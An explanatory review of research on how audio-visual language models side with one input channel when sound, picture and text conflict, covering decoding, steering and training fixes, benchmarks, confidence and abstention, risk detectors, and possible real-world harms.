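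On AVHBench, CAD raised Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's accuracy from 76.1% to 84.1%, compared with 81.2% for MAD. Without the two conflict measures, CAD reached 80.7%, so the measures account for a little under half of the improvement. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that they tuned CAD's settings by hand, which may limit how well it transfers to other models and tests. They didn't compare CAD with RED, which appeared a month later.

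These methods depend on the question to indicate the right channel. When the question doesn't do this, as with "How does she feel?", MAD and RED can strengthen both channels but cannot determine which is more reliable. CAD can favour the more decisive answer, but a model may give a decisive answer even when it has misread the face.

### From instructions to steering

The easiest correction is to tell the model which channel to trust. This is often not enough, because questions in MMA-Bench already name the channel and many models still answer from the picture. More forceful instructions can help. When Billa told Gemini to ignore a false transcript, it followed the transcript less than half as often.

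In *Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multi-modal LLMs*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared plain instructions with steering, a method that adds a vector to the model's internal states. They tested both on 2,000 conflicts between an image and a written passage. The models could answer more than 95% of the questions from either source alone, so recognition failures explain few of the results.

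To find the vector, they run each question twice, once with an instruction to answer from the image and once with an instruction to answer from the text. They record the vector at the prompt's last token in a chosen layer, and average the differences over $N$ questions:

$$u = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(x_i^{\text{text}} - x_i^{\text{image}}\right)$$

Averaging cancels much of what is specific to each question and leaves a vector that represents "trust the text", with the opposite direction representing "trust the image". The researchers choose a layer where the difference is large and consistent, typically between layers 20 and 23, and add the vector to every token there while the model writes its answer.

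They scale $u$ to roughly the length of an ordinary state vector. If states have an average length of 100 and $u$ has a length of 5, the multiplier is 20. This is a large change to the state, but much smaller ones had no noticeable effect, and much larger ones made the model produce repetitive, meaningless text. The table gives the share of answers that followed the target.

| Model and target | Unmodified | Instruction | Steering |
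|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, image | 15.3% | 32.3% | 48.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, image | 37.5% | 52.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, text | 35.4% | 37.7% | 63.6% |
| InternVL3-8B, text | 20.9% | 31.6% | 42.8% |

Steering worked better than the instruction in all four models, although the steering vector comes from the same kind of instruction. The request is evidently represented inside the model but often has too little effect on its answer. Adding four examples to the prompt narrowed the gap, raising Qwen2.5-VL's share to 61.1% but Qwen2-VL's only to 17.2%. Even with steering, two of the models followed the target less than half the time.

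Steering shifts a model's preference in one direction, whether or not that corrects a bias. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) reports that stronger steering consistently moved a model's preference from image towards text. But the model's original preference depended on the order of the inputs, so steering that corrected a preference for the image in one order worsened a preference for the text in the other.

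Pan, Lu and colleagues (November 2026) make the push more selective in *Beyond Modality Preference* by finding attention heads that affect which source the model follows. They take a head's output from an image-only run, insert it into a run where image and text conflict, and measure how much the balance between the two answers changes. They then do the same with the head's output from a text-only run. A head qualifies if its image-only output shifts the balance towards the image's answer and its text-only output shifts it towards the text's. Ten examples are enough to find such heads, and the same heads work across several tests. This is a sounder way to choose heads than by their attention ratios, because a head can attend heavily to a channel without affecting the answer.

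The method adds a constant to the attention scores of the trusted channel's tokens in those heads and subtracts it from the other channel's. A constant of 1 multiplies the ratio between their weights by $e^2$, about 7.4. Pan and colleagues report that this can steer answers towards either source. An adaptive version compares the model's image-only and text-only predictions and uses a larger constant the more they differ, so it has little effect when the inputs match.

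All this evidence on steering comes from images and text. The same steps could produce a direction for "trust the sound", but steering might work differently with sound, especially if the model represents sound less clearly than text.

### Costs and side effects

Instructions add only a few words to the prompt, and they work with any model. Attention reallocation and steering change calculations within a single run, though steering first needs a batch of paired runs to find its direction. Contrastive decoding needs extra runs for each answer. RED took 1.5 times as long as usual to produce the first word, and MAD took 2.6 times as long, averaged over three models and three tests. All of these methods except instructions need access to the model's scores or internal states, which providers of closed models often don't give.

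Attention reallocation, steering, and Piao and colleagues' contrast method all need someone to decide in advance which channel to strengthen. RED infers this from the question, but a wrong inference can lower accuracy. When Ra and colleagues deliberately gave RED the wrong type of evidence, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's accuracy on MUSIC-AVQA fell to 59.5%, five points below the unmodified model. Accuracy was 67.1% with RED's own choices and 67.7% with the test's labels of which channel each question needs.

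Even a correct choice can have side effects. RED improved VideoLLaMA2.1's accuracy on questions about sound by 5.6 points but lowered its accuracy on questions about the picture by 2 points. A channel that misleads the model when the channels conflict may also help it when they agree. In one of Pan and colleagues' tests, a Qwen3 model answered 85.4% of questions correctly from the image alone and 94.5% with matching text. With conflicting text, only 47.3% of its answers followed the image. Removing the text would restore the 85.4% in conflicts but lose about nine points when the text was right.

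## Can training teach a model to use the right channel?

Training can teach a model to answer from the channel a question names, even when the other channel contradicts it. There is much less evidence that training can teach a model to detect the contradiction. Most of the methods use clips whose sound and picture don't match, because ordinary clips don't penalise a model for guessing the sound from the picture. If a video of a church bell is paired with the sound of barking, that guess is wrong, and training adjusts the model's weights towards using the sound.

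### Fine-tuning on swapped clips

Chen and colleagues, who built MMA-Bench, made a training set of the same kind. They started with 1,207 clips whose sound and picture matched, covering 58 classes of sound, and combined each with ten clips from other classes to make 12,070 swapped clips, for a total of 13,277. They repeated the matched clips ten times so that half of the examples were matched. They trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to answer one question about the picture and one about the sound of each clip.

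The researchers left the original weights fixed and trained small additions to them, a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). For a weight matrix $W$, the tuned model uses

$$W' = W + BA$$

$W$ is a $d \times d$ matrix, $B$ is $d \times r$, and $A$ is $r \times d$, where $r$ is much smaller than $d$. With $d = 3{,}584$ and $r = 8$, for example, $W$ contains about 12.8 million numbers, while $B$ and $A$ together contain about 57,000.

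| Question and clips | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Picture, matched | 76.68% | 94.68% |
| Picture, swapped | 58.72% | 94.37% |
| Sound, matched | 46.60% | 88.14% |
| Sound, swapped | 25.16% | 79.79% |
| Sound, black frames | 33.74% | 82.52% |

After training, the model correctly answered more than three times as many sound questions about swapped clips as Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Gemini had no training on this task.

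The last row of the table suggests that most of the gain came from the model becoming much better at naming sounds, or at least at choosing the right name from the list. Accuracy rose by 49 points even with black frames, when there was no picture to ignore. Before training, replacing the black frames with a conflicting picture lowered accuracy by 9 points, or by about 20 if the black-frame score understates how well the model recognised sounds. After training, the same change lowered it by 3 points. Even on the higher estimate, learning to resist the picture accounts for less than half of the 55-point gain.

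Qwen2.5-Omni had also filtered the clips in both the training and test sets. The filter kept only sounds that the model identified as audible with the frames blacked out, but before training the model picked the wrong class for about two thirds of them. Its tendency to answer "yes" may explain some of the difference, and unfamiliarity with the list of classes probably explains some too. The filter also left few sounds in the test set that this model can't detect, so its accuracy on unfiltered recordings could be lower.

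### How far does the improvement carry over?

The training and test clips come from the same YouTube collection and are paired with the same questions, so a model could score well because it is familiar with the format. Chen and colleagues checked for this in several ways.

First, they trained the model on 29 of the 58 classes and tested it on all of them. On swapped clips, its accuracy on sound rose from 24.6% to 55.1% for unseen classes and from 27.4% to 53.1% for trained classes, so it had learned more than a set of particular sounds. Its accuracy on matched clips from the trained classes barely changed, from 41.4% to 43.2%. Oddly, this left it less accurate when the picture agreed with the sound than when it didn't. It may have partly learned to avoid whatever answer the picture suggested, which would help on swapped clips and hurt on matched ones.

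On AVHBench, which has different clips and yes/no questions, the fully trained model improved from 71.67% to 79.86% on questions about sound and from 80.65% to 85.32% on questions about the picture. These gains are much smaller than those on MMA-Bench, but they are better evidence of a general skill. On questions about whether sound and picture match, accuracy was at chance, 49.57%, both before and after training. The training set had no examples that required comparing the channels. The identical scores suggest that the model gave the same answer to nearly every question before and after training.

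The new ability to use sound is also fragile. When a false caption came before the question, the trained model correctly answered 28.6% of sound questions about matched clips, compared with 91.9% of picture questions. When 10,000 random text tokens came after the question, its accuracy on sound was 28.4%, lower than the 34.8% it had scored before training.

Asking the trained model to think step by step lowered its accuracy on questions about the sound of swapped clips from 79.8% to 55.1%. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model describes the picture as it reasons and then relies on that description. Training on short answers may instead have made it worse at long ones, but its accuracy on picture questions didn't fall, which favours their explanation.

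When the list of answers included "None of the above", the trained model chose that option for 90.3% of picture questions about black frames, up from 10.9%, but never for sound questions about silent clips. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model still guesses the sound from the visible object. However, without the extra option, it picked the class of the missing sound in only 16.2% of silent clips, down from 54.4%. It seems to have mostly stopped guessing from the picture and started naming some other sound.

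Training on swapped clips doesn't always help. When Baid and colleagues trained VideoLLaMA2 to caption them, its accuracy on AVHBench stayed at 74.0% for sound questions and fell from 77.2% to 64.3% for picture questions. They got much better results when they trained on similar clips with a different objective.

### Contrasting answers and soundtracks

Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of a given answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also uses a second answer for the model to avoid. Its loss is

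$$L = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid c)} - \ln\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid c)}\right]\right)$$

The input is $c$, the preferred answer is $y^+$ and the rejected answer is $y^-$. The model in training is $p_\theta$, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the original. The function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant, 0.1 in this work. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is $\ln 2$, about 0.69. If the preferred answer becomes $e^5$ (about 150) times as likely as in the frozen copy and the rejected answer about 1/150 as likely, the bracket is 10 and the loss falls to 0.31.

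DPO training on ordinary clips has the same weakness as other training. A model can learn to prefer "A bell rings loudly" because it sees a bell. Baid and colleagues therefore designed audio-contrastive preference optimisation (ACPO), which builds two kinds of pair from swapped clips.

For example, a clip of a church bell might have the caption "A bell swings in a tower and rings loudly." GPT-5 splits the caption into a visual part, "A bell swings in a tower", and an audible part, "A bell rings loudly". The researchers then replace the ringing with barking from another clip, whose audible caption is "A dog barks."

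One kind of pair contrasts two answers to the same input. The model gets the bell video with the barking and the request "Describe what you hear." The preferred answer is "A dog barks", and the rejected answer is "A bell swings in a tower".

The other kind keeps the answer and contrasts two soundtracks. The request is now to describe what is seen and heard, and the answer is the full original caption, $y$. With video $v$, ringing $a_A$ and barking $a_B$, the loss becomes

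$$L = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{p_\theta(y\mid v,a_A)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid v,a_A)} - \ln\frac{p_\theta(y\mid v,a_B)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid v,a_B)}\right]\right)$$

This loss does not change if the model makes the caption more likely by the same factor with both soundtracks, so the model can reduce the loss only by responding to the difference in sound.

The two kinds of pair cover different errors. The rejected answer in the first kind describes the scene. Only the second kind penalizes the more typical mistake of reporting that a bell is ringing, because the caption mentions the ringing.

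### Results of preference training

ACPO builds on *OmniDPO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). In some of OmniDPO's pairs, a vision-language model writes the preferred answer from the video and a written description of the sound, and the rejected answer from the video alone. Other pairs keep the same answer but add random noise to the video or the sound. Noise makes a bell harder to hear but doesn't make it sound like a dog, so these pairs contain no real conflict between sound and video.

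Baid and colleagues compared the methods on VideoLLaMA2, training only the adapter that feeds sound into the language model. ACPO training took about three hours on one GPU. The table gives results for captions of swapped clips. METEOR is the same kind of measure as CIDEr.

| Training | AVHBench: questions about sound | CMM: absent sounds rejected | CMM: present sounds reported | Sound captions (CIDEr) | Picture captions (METEOR) |
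|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 64.5% | 82.0% | 13.1 | 23.2 |
| Fine-tuning on ordinary captions | 76.2% | 71.5% | 80.5% | 16.9 | 20.9 |
| DPO on ordinary clips | 76.0% | 72.0% | 82.5% | 16.5 | 23.2 |
| OmniDPO | 78.4% | 77.5% | 77.0% | 18.9 | 21.4 |
| ACPO | 79.9% | 82.0% | 80.5% | 30.6 | 20.2 |

With ACPO, the model correctly rejected 82.0% of the absent sounds that the video suggested on CMM, up from 64.5%. The share of real sounds it reported fell by only 1.5 points, so a stronger tendency to answer "no" can't explain the improvement.

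ACPO's lead over OmniDPO is less certain. It is nine of the 200 questions about absent sounds on CMM and 1.5 points on AVHBench. The lead in sound captions is much larger, but ACPO trains the model to write short captions of this kind, so some of that lead may reflect style. ACPO also takes 40% of its training pairs from OmniDPO, so it is more an extension of that method than an alternative to it.

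The ranking could be different on another model. Baid and colleagues used ACPO to raise Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on AVHBench's sound questions from 66.7% to 69.3%, training only the audio adapter and some added LoRA weights. Chen, Zhang and colleagues report a larger rise with OmniDPO, from 67.6% to 77.5%, but they retrained all of the model's weights.

Baid and colleagues also trained VideoLLaMA2 on each kind of pair separately. Pairs that contrast answers worked worst when the soundtrack hadn't been swapped and best when the new soundtrack was very unlike the picture. Pairs that contrast soundtracks worked better when the replacement was similar to the original, perhaps because the model had to detect finer differences. But training on these pairs alone made the model less accurate on picture questions than it was with no training, which suggests it overcorrected towards sound.

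The full method mostly avoids this. Accuracy on AVHBench's picture questions rose from 77.2% to 77.7%, but some other results got slightly worse. On CMM's items that test over-reliance on sound, the model rejected 82.0% of absent objects, down from 84.5%. Picture captions lost 2 to 3 points on METEOR, while their CIDEr scores changed by less than a point. In one example, the caption described a package with a sandwich in it as "crumpling plastic".

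OmniDPO shows a similar interaction between channels. When Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Omni only on pairs with noisy video, its accuracy on AVHBench's sound questions fell slightly, and in one of CMM's groups, the share of absent sounds it rejected fell from 78.0% to 63.0%. Adding pairs with noisy sound removed the problem.

### Separate experts with a limited gate

Han and colleagues built MoSEAR, a system for recognising emotions, without training it on specially constructed conflicts. They added three sets of trainable LoRA weights, called experts, to a frozen model. One expert processes video tokens, another processes sound and text tokens, and the third processes all tokens.

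A gate sets the weight of the two specialised experts for each clip:

$$\lambda = \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon\,\tanh\!\big(f(\bar v, \bar n)\big)$$

Here $\bar v$ is the average of the video tokens, $\bar n$ is the average of the sound and text tokens, and $f$ is a small network. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1 and $\epsilon$ is 0.1, $\lambda$ always lies between 0.4 and 0.6. A layer's output for a video token $v$ or a sound or text token $n$ is then

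$$y(v) = F(v) + E_o(v) + \lambda E_v(v), \qquad y(n) = F(n) + E_o(n) + (1-\lambda)E_n(n)$$

where $F$ is the frozen part of the layer, $E_o$ is the shared expert, and $E_v$ and $E_n$ are the specialised ones.

The limit is meant to stop the model from relying too much on one channel. But when an actor's smile is plainly false and the voice gives the right answer, the lowest possible $\lambda$ still leaves the visual expert with 80% of the influence it has when $\lambda$ is one half. Even a $\lambda$ of zero wouldn't remove the face, because the frozen layer and the shared expert would still process its tokens, and other tokens could still attend to them. The gate only adjusts how much extra processing each kind of token gets, so the model has to discount the face elsewhere. The gate also can't favour the tone of voice over the words, since one expert handles both.

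Han and colleagues found that an $\epsilon$ of 0.1 worked better than 0, which fixes the weights at one half, or 0.5, which removes the limit. They chose this value on two general emotion tests, so a larger one might work better when sound and video conflict. The gate doesn't seem to matter much, since replacing it with a simple average lowered the scores on those tests by about one point.

The full system, including the attention reallocation it applies when it runs, did better than Emotion-LLaMA on every part of CA-MER.

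| Clips | Accuracy, Emotion-LLaMA | Accuracy, MoSEAR | Recall, Emotion-LLaMA | Recall, MoSEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face right | 47.66% | 58.42% | 51.45% | 54.28% |
| Voice right | 59.94% | 65.33% | 51.63% | 55.26% |
| Face and voice agree | 59.23% | 67.68% | 63.80% | 65.87% |
| All | 55.61% | 63.81% | 55.63% | 58.47% |

The gap in accuracy between voice and face clips fell from 12.3 to 6.9 points, but the experts contributed little to the drop. Measured by the average of accuracy and recall, the gap narrowed from 6.2 to 5.6 points with the experts alone. Adding attention reallocation brought it to 3.9, no lower than with reallocation alone. The experts did raise scores on all three kinds of clip by about 4 to 5 points, so they made the model better at judging emotions overall.

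People rated MoSEAR's explanations 6.00 out of 10 on face clips and 7.16 on voice clips. Both scores were higher than Emotion-LLaMA's, but the gap between face and voice clips was also wider, at 1.16 points compared with 0.74 for Emotion-LLaMA.

### Rewarding separate accounts of sound and picture

Some researchers train the model's reasoning as well as its answers, using reinforcement learning. In the common version, called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several responses to the same question and a program gives each one a reward. Response $i$ then gets an advantage of

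$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

and training makes responses with positive advantages more likely. Rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0, for example, become advantages of about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4.

Ye and colleagues, who built AV-ConfuseBench, trained Qwen2.5-Omni-3B with a method called RL-CoMM. The model describes the audio, then the video, and then answers. A separate audio-language model writes a reference description of the audio. Qwen receives one reward if its audio description closely resembles the reference and its answer is correct. It receives another for a correct answer and for coherence between its audio and video descriptions. A second stage of training increases its confidence in its answers.

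Two features of this design could limit what it teaches. The audio-language model already has the correct answer when it writes its account, so it may describe what the answer implies instead of what is in the recording. The coherence reward makes sense for the ordinary clips used in training. On a swapped clip, however, accurate accounts of a bell and a bark don't cohere, so the reward would favour an inaccurate account.

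On the 73 muted-instrument questions, where the answer is always "no", the number of correct answers rose from 6 to 20. Plain GRPO got 11 right and supervised fine-tuning got 4. All of these scores are far below the 36 or 37 expected from guessing. On AVHBench, accuracy rose by 13 points on questions about the picture and by 6 on questions about sound, although the method mainly aimed to improve the use of sound.

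Even when a model writes separate accounts of the sound and the picture, the picture can still influence the account of the sound if the model can see it while writing. *Seeing What Should Be Heard* gives an example of a model trained with reinforcement learning that still described a soundtrack in terms of the beach in the image. But training did help in 67 of 260 conflicts, where the starting model followed the image and both the repaired model and the version with further reinforcement learning followed the sound.

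Li, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Separate First, Fuse Later*, block some of the connections between channels. The model first writes about the video, when it can't attend to the sound tokens, and then about the sound, when it can't attend to the video tokens or to what it wrote about them. Finally, it writes a summary and an answer with access to everything.

The model also earns a reward for naming the channel that a question needs. To label the questions, Li and colleagues tested Qwen3-Omni on ordinary clips with sound alone, video alone, and both. If it could answer a question with sound alone and with both, but not with video alone, they labelled the question "audio". This gave them about 14,000 labelled questions.

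The separation is probably incomplete. If the question comes after the clip, its tokens can take in information from both channels, as Suharitdamrong and colleagues found, and the model can still attend to those tokens while it describes the sound. But the structure still seems to help. With Qwen3-Omni-30B, the full method raised accuracy on AVHBench's sound questions by 6.5 points, compared with 0.9 for ordinary GRPO on the same data. The smaller Qwen2.5-Omni-7B gained only 0.9 points from the full method.

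Other rewards encourage a model to use both channels. *OmniVideo-R1* (2026) rewards a model for doing better with sound and video together than with either alone. *OmniSeek* (2026) estimates how much a response depends on each channel and bases the reward on the smaller amount. If the dependence is 0.6 on the picture and 0.1 on the sound, the reward is based on 0.1, so using the picture heavily can't make up for using the sound very little. This suits questions that need both channels, such as which of two visible musicians is playing. It would be the wrong reward for "What do you hear?" on a swapped clip, where a good answer shouldn't depend on the picture.

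### Obeying the question, hearing better or noticing a conflict

A model can score higher on swapped clips by keeping to the channel the question asks about or by recognising more sounds, without noticing that the sound and video conflict. AVHBench's matching questions require it to notice the conflict, and results on them differ sharply from results on questions about sound.

| Method and model | Questions about sound | Whether sound and picture match |
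|---|---|---|
| Swapped clips, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B (Chen and colleagues) | 71.7% to 79.9% | 49.6% to 49.6% |
| RL-CoMM, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B (Ye and colleagues) | 59.7% to 65.6% | 48.8% to 51.9% |
| Separate accounts, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B (Li and colleagues) | 61.4% to 62.3% | 61.5% to 59.5% |
| Separate accounts, Qwen3-Omni-30B (Li and colleagues) | 74.3% to 80.8% | 66.4% to 79.6% |

Only Qwen3-Omni became clearly better at noticing mismatches. Ordinary GRPO on the same data raised its matching score to 73.1%, so about half of the gain came from the data and reasoning practice. The rest may come from comparing two separate accounts. Since the same method didn't help Qwen2.5-Omni, the comparison may work only if the model can already describe each channel fairly well.

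Chen and colleagues' training on swapped clips taught the model both to name sounds and to answer from the channel the question asks about. Learning to name sounds was probably the larger part. The two are harder to separate for ACPO on VideoLLaMA2. The language model's weights stayed fixed, so the improvement must come from changes to the sound tokens. Those tokens may describe the sound more accurately, or they may have more influence on the answer, which would also explain why some versions overcorrected. Testing the trained model with black frames would help distinguish these explanations, because extra influence matters less when there is no competing picture.

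Both teams had thousands of swapped clips, but neither trained a model to report the disagreement when a question isn't specifically about the sound or the video. Such examples would be easy to write. For the video of a bell with a barking soundtrack, the preferred answer to "What is happening?" could mention the bell, the barking and the mismatch, and the rejected answer could mention only the bell.

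## What does this mean for the reliability of systems in use?

When a model uses the picture to answer a question about the sound, its answer reads like any other. Qwen2.5-Omni called a helicopter that wasn't on the soundtrack "clear and distinct", and someone who had only that description would have no reason to doubt it. Such answers are also usually right on ordinary recordings, so a user can rely on a model for a long time without noticing the problem, and an average test score can hide it too.

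### How an average hides the failure

Suppose a model names sounds correctly on 90% of clips whose sound and picture match, but on only 20% of clips where they conflict. If 2% of the clips in a test conflict, its overall accuracy is

$$0.98 \times 0.90 + 0.02 \times 0.20 = 0.886$$

The model's overall accuracy is 88.6%, only 1.4 points below its score on matched clips. Out of 1,000 clips, it gets 114 wrong, and only 16 of those involve a conflict between sound and video. Someone reviewing the errors could easily mistake those 16 for ordinary ones.

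The average can also rank models in the wrong order. A second model that gets 91% of the matched clips right and none of the conflicting ones would score 89.2%, slightly higher than the first. Raising the first model's accuracy on conflicting clips from 20% to 80% would add only 1.2 points to its average, so a developer who relies on the average has little reason to make that improvement.

These figures are invented, and the real share of conflicting clips depends on how a system is used. If a fifth of clips conflicted, perhaps because a camera often picked up sounds from outside its view, the first model's accuracy would be 76%.

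### Do models decline when they should?

One safeguard would be for a model to decline to answer when its evidence is contradictory. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez, March 2026) tested whether ten models do this. Its test set, OMD-Bench, covers 27 objects and events, such as a barking dog or someone playing a guitar. Each has a video, a sound recording and a written passage, and people could recognise it from any one of these at least 93% of the time.

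The 255 questions require the model to recognise the subject and know a fact about it, such as how many strings a guitar has. The researchers made eight versions of each question by replacing every combination of the three channels, from none to all, with content about other subjects. They did this once with real media and once with AI-generated video and sound, which gave 4,080 items. Each item has five options, one of which is to decline.

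On the AI-generated half, the models' average accuracy was 90.0% with nothing replaced, 81.2% with one channel replaced and 61.6% with two. Replacing only the text lowered accuracy by about 20 points, replacing only the video by 6, and replacing only the sound by less than 1. When only the sound was original, accuracy was 36.4%. The models depended more on text here than in most of Yan and colleagues' tests, possibly because the passages contain more detail than a one-line statement.

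When all three channels had been replaced, human annotators judged that declining to answer was right for about 98% of items. The next table shows how often five of the models declined and how their confidence changed. Confidence is the probability a model gives to the option it chooses. The researchers calculated it in two ways, so confidence figures are safer to compare within a row than between rows.

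| Model | Accuracy, nothing replaced | Declined, all replaced | Confidence, nothing replaced | Confidence, all replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 96.5% | 59.6% | 99.7% | 96.9% |
| Qwen3-Omni Instruct | 91.0% | 63.9% | 94.9% | 80.5% |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 91.0% | 14.9% | 93.2% | 72.8% |
| VITA-1.5 | 87.1% | 44.3% | 93.1% | 75.5% |
| Phi-4 | 85.5% | 18.4% | 91.7% | 72.4% |

Confidence fell as the evidence got worse, but far too slowly. Gemini 2.5 responded correctly to only 60.0% of the items with every channel replaced, yet its average confidence was still about 97%. A warning shown to users whenever confidence dropped below 90% would probably miss most of these errors.

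Al Nazi and colleagues also conclude that models decline too often when two channels have been replaced. This conclusion is more debatable, because the three channels may then show three different subjects, as they may when all three have been replaced, and it isn't obvious why the original subject should count as correct. It probably does because the replacements usually match none of the listed answers, so only one option has any support. A model without the list couldn't tell the two situations apart, and declining would be sensible in both.

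Two Qwen3-Omni models did much worse without a list of answer options. With two channels replaced, their accuracy fell from about 66% to about 6%, though this may reflect the missing list more than the models' abilities. It is more worrying that, with all three channels replaced, the models refused appropriately 8% to 22% of the time, compared with 57% to 72% when declining was one of the options. People normally ask questions without a list of options, so the multiple-choice results probably make the models look more cautious than they would be in use.

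Asking models to reason step by step had mixed effects. Gemini 2.0's accuracy on unaltered items rose from 89.8% to 95.6%, but the rate at which it declined to answer when everything had been replaced fell from 81.4% to 50.8%. The confidence of both Qwen3-Omni models rose to 100% in every condition. A model has usually reached an answer in its written reasoning before it chooses a letter, so its confidence probably reflects that reasoning more than the evidence.

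### Contradictions that have a right answer

Some contradictions can be resolved, so declining to answer isn't always the best response. *C3PO* (Mukherjee, Negi and colleagues, 2026), a test set from August with over 3,300 items, includes many of these, called counterfactual conflicts. In one, a man loses his grip and balance while lifting a television, and a voice says that he tripped over a toolbox. Asked what really made him drop it, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered that he had let go to swat at an insect, which neither the video nor the voice supports.

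The other items have no contradiction, but the model has to combine information from several channels. For example, a silent video shows someone washing vegetables and then chopping them, spoken instructions start with the chopping, and the model has to say which step is missing from the instructions. Models write their own short answers to both kinds of question.

People got 88.64% right and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, got 73.17%. The gap is approximate because the human score comes from only 250 items, chosen to cover different levels of difficulty, with one answer per item, while the models answered the full set. An earlier Gemini model wrote the items, which Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge may favour the Gemini family.

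Both scores cover the whole test, so the 15-point gap doesn't measure how badly the model handles conflict. Weighting Gemini 3.1 Pro's published scores by the number of items in each group gives about 74% on conflicts and 73% on the other items. Contradictions seem no harder for this model than combining information. The same calculation for Qwen3-Omni gives about 43% and 57%, so conflict is a problem for the open model in particular.

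Mukherjee and colleagues attribute 86% to 95% of failures across ten models to one channel dominating the answer. This category is broad because it includes answers based on the model's prior assumptions, which they count as text dominance even though the text in these items is mostly just the question.

Average accuracy was 56 points higher on the easiest type of conflict than on the hardest. The easiest type includes an explicit disclaimer, such as a statement that the ruler in view is only illustrative. In the hardest, a voice confidently gives the wrong cause for an event on screen. Models evidently do much better when the input indicates what to disregard, but ordinary recordings rarely do this.

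### Can a system warn its user?

A model could detect a conflict and report it, but models rarely did so unprompted in Tri-PvP. VideoLLaMA2 was still near chance at judging whether sound and picture match after Sudheer and colleagues tuned it in three ways. A developer could instead add a detector that checks for signs of a problem inside the model.

Yan and colleagues built a risk score from the probes they had trained to predict which channel a model follows. For each question, they specified which channels might mislead the model. For a question about sound, these are the picture and the text. The score is the probability the probe assigns to those channels. The probes were not trained on the tests they were used for, which makes the results more encouraging.

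The main measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. A useless detector scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. POPE, in the next table, consists of questions about whether objects are present in images.

| Model | POPE | AVHBench: questions about sound | AVHBench: questions about the picture |
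|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Average | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.74 |

The paper's headline figure of 94% is the detector's average on POPE, which tests images and text. The detector is clearly weaker on conflicts between sound and video.

A detector with an AUROC of 0.76 would produce many false alarms. It might catch 70% of wrong answers but also flag 30% of right ones. If the model is wrong 10% of the time, 1,000 answers would produce 70 correct warnings and 270 false ones. With about four in five warnings false, users would probably start to ignore them. In the actual test, Qwen2.5-Omni got about half of the AVHBench sound items wrong. Even at the best threshold, the detector's F1 score was 0.72, compared with 0.67 for flagging every answer.

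The test also used only questions whose correct answer is "no", so every error was a wrong "yes". It therefore didn't measure how often the detector would flag a correct "yes". If a dog is visible and is barking, the picture supports the right answer, so a high probability for the picture would not indicate an error.

The detector needs to know which channel the question is about, as do the decoding methods that match the correction to the question. *Devils in Question Relay* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Omni-7B identified the required channel for 99.85% of questions, which suggests that misreading the question isn't the main cause of its errors. But some questions, such as "Is she upset?", don't name a channel. The probes also need access to a model's internal states, so outside developers can't add them to a closed model.

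Two other measurements might signal whether an answer is right. Deng and colleagues found that the measure of conflict in their decoding method was distributed differently for right and wrong answers on CMM. Mukherjee and colleagues found that attention in the middle layers was spread more evenly across text, sound and images when the model answered correctly. This difference was statistically clear in five of six comparisons, but it was at most 0.17 bits, and they left out video because of memory limits.

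A cruder warning might be more useful than a risk score, which doesn't tell the user what the sound and picture disagree about. The system could answer a question from the sound alone and from the picture alone, and show both answers when they differ: "The picture suggests a siren, but the soundtrack seems to contain only speech." This requires extra runs of the model, and it can't help if the model doesn't recognise the sound.

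### Where the failure could do harm

#### A siren out of view

Selvakumar and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should respond to an ambulance it can't see. In their hypothetical scene, a car and a dog are visible but silent, and the only sound is a siren. A model that follows the picture reports an engine and barking but leaves out the siren. They cite no actual accident. Small open models made this kind of error in their tests, but the tests don't show that any car relies on such a model to detect sirens. A separate siren detector that receives only sound couldn't be misled by the picture.

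#### Judging whether someone is distressed

It is harder to predict here which channel will mislead a model. Judging by the emotion tests, the words might mislead it when a caller says "I'm fine" in a shaking voice, and a composed face might mislead it when the words are neutral. Those tests used actors, film clips and staged or recorded conversations, so they are only indirect evidence of harm to someone in real distress.

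#### Monitoring with poor sound

Al Nazi and colleagues mention a surveillance system that receives garbled sound with clear video. Relying on the video is often right, but it is dangerous when only the sound contains evidence of an emergency, such as a call for help from outside the frame. Video that shows nothing unusual could lead the model to report that nothing is wrong. They also mention a medical assistant whose clinical notes conflict with a scan. Their results suggest that the notes would be more likely than the scan to mislead it.

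They present both as possible uses and cite no incident. OMD-Bench also doesn't test garbled sound directly, because it replaces whole channels with clear content about something else. Al Nazi and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to background noise or a partly blocked view.

#### Help for blind people

This is the only one of these uses where errors have been observed in practice. Chang, Natalie and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance*, accompanied eight blind or low-vision people as they used ChatGPT's live video feature to identify objects and find their way around unfamiliar places. The feature did well with static scenes. When one participant held up three chocolate bars and asked which had the most cocoa, it answered correctly from the labels. But it also gave wrong confirmations and potentially harmful guidance,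 and it sometimes asked participants to check things by eye.

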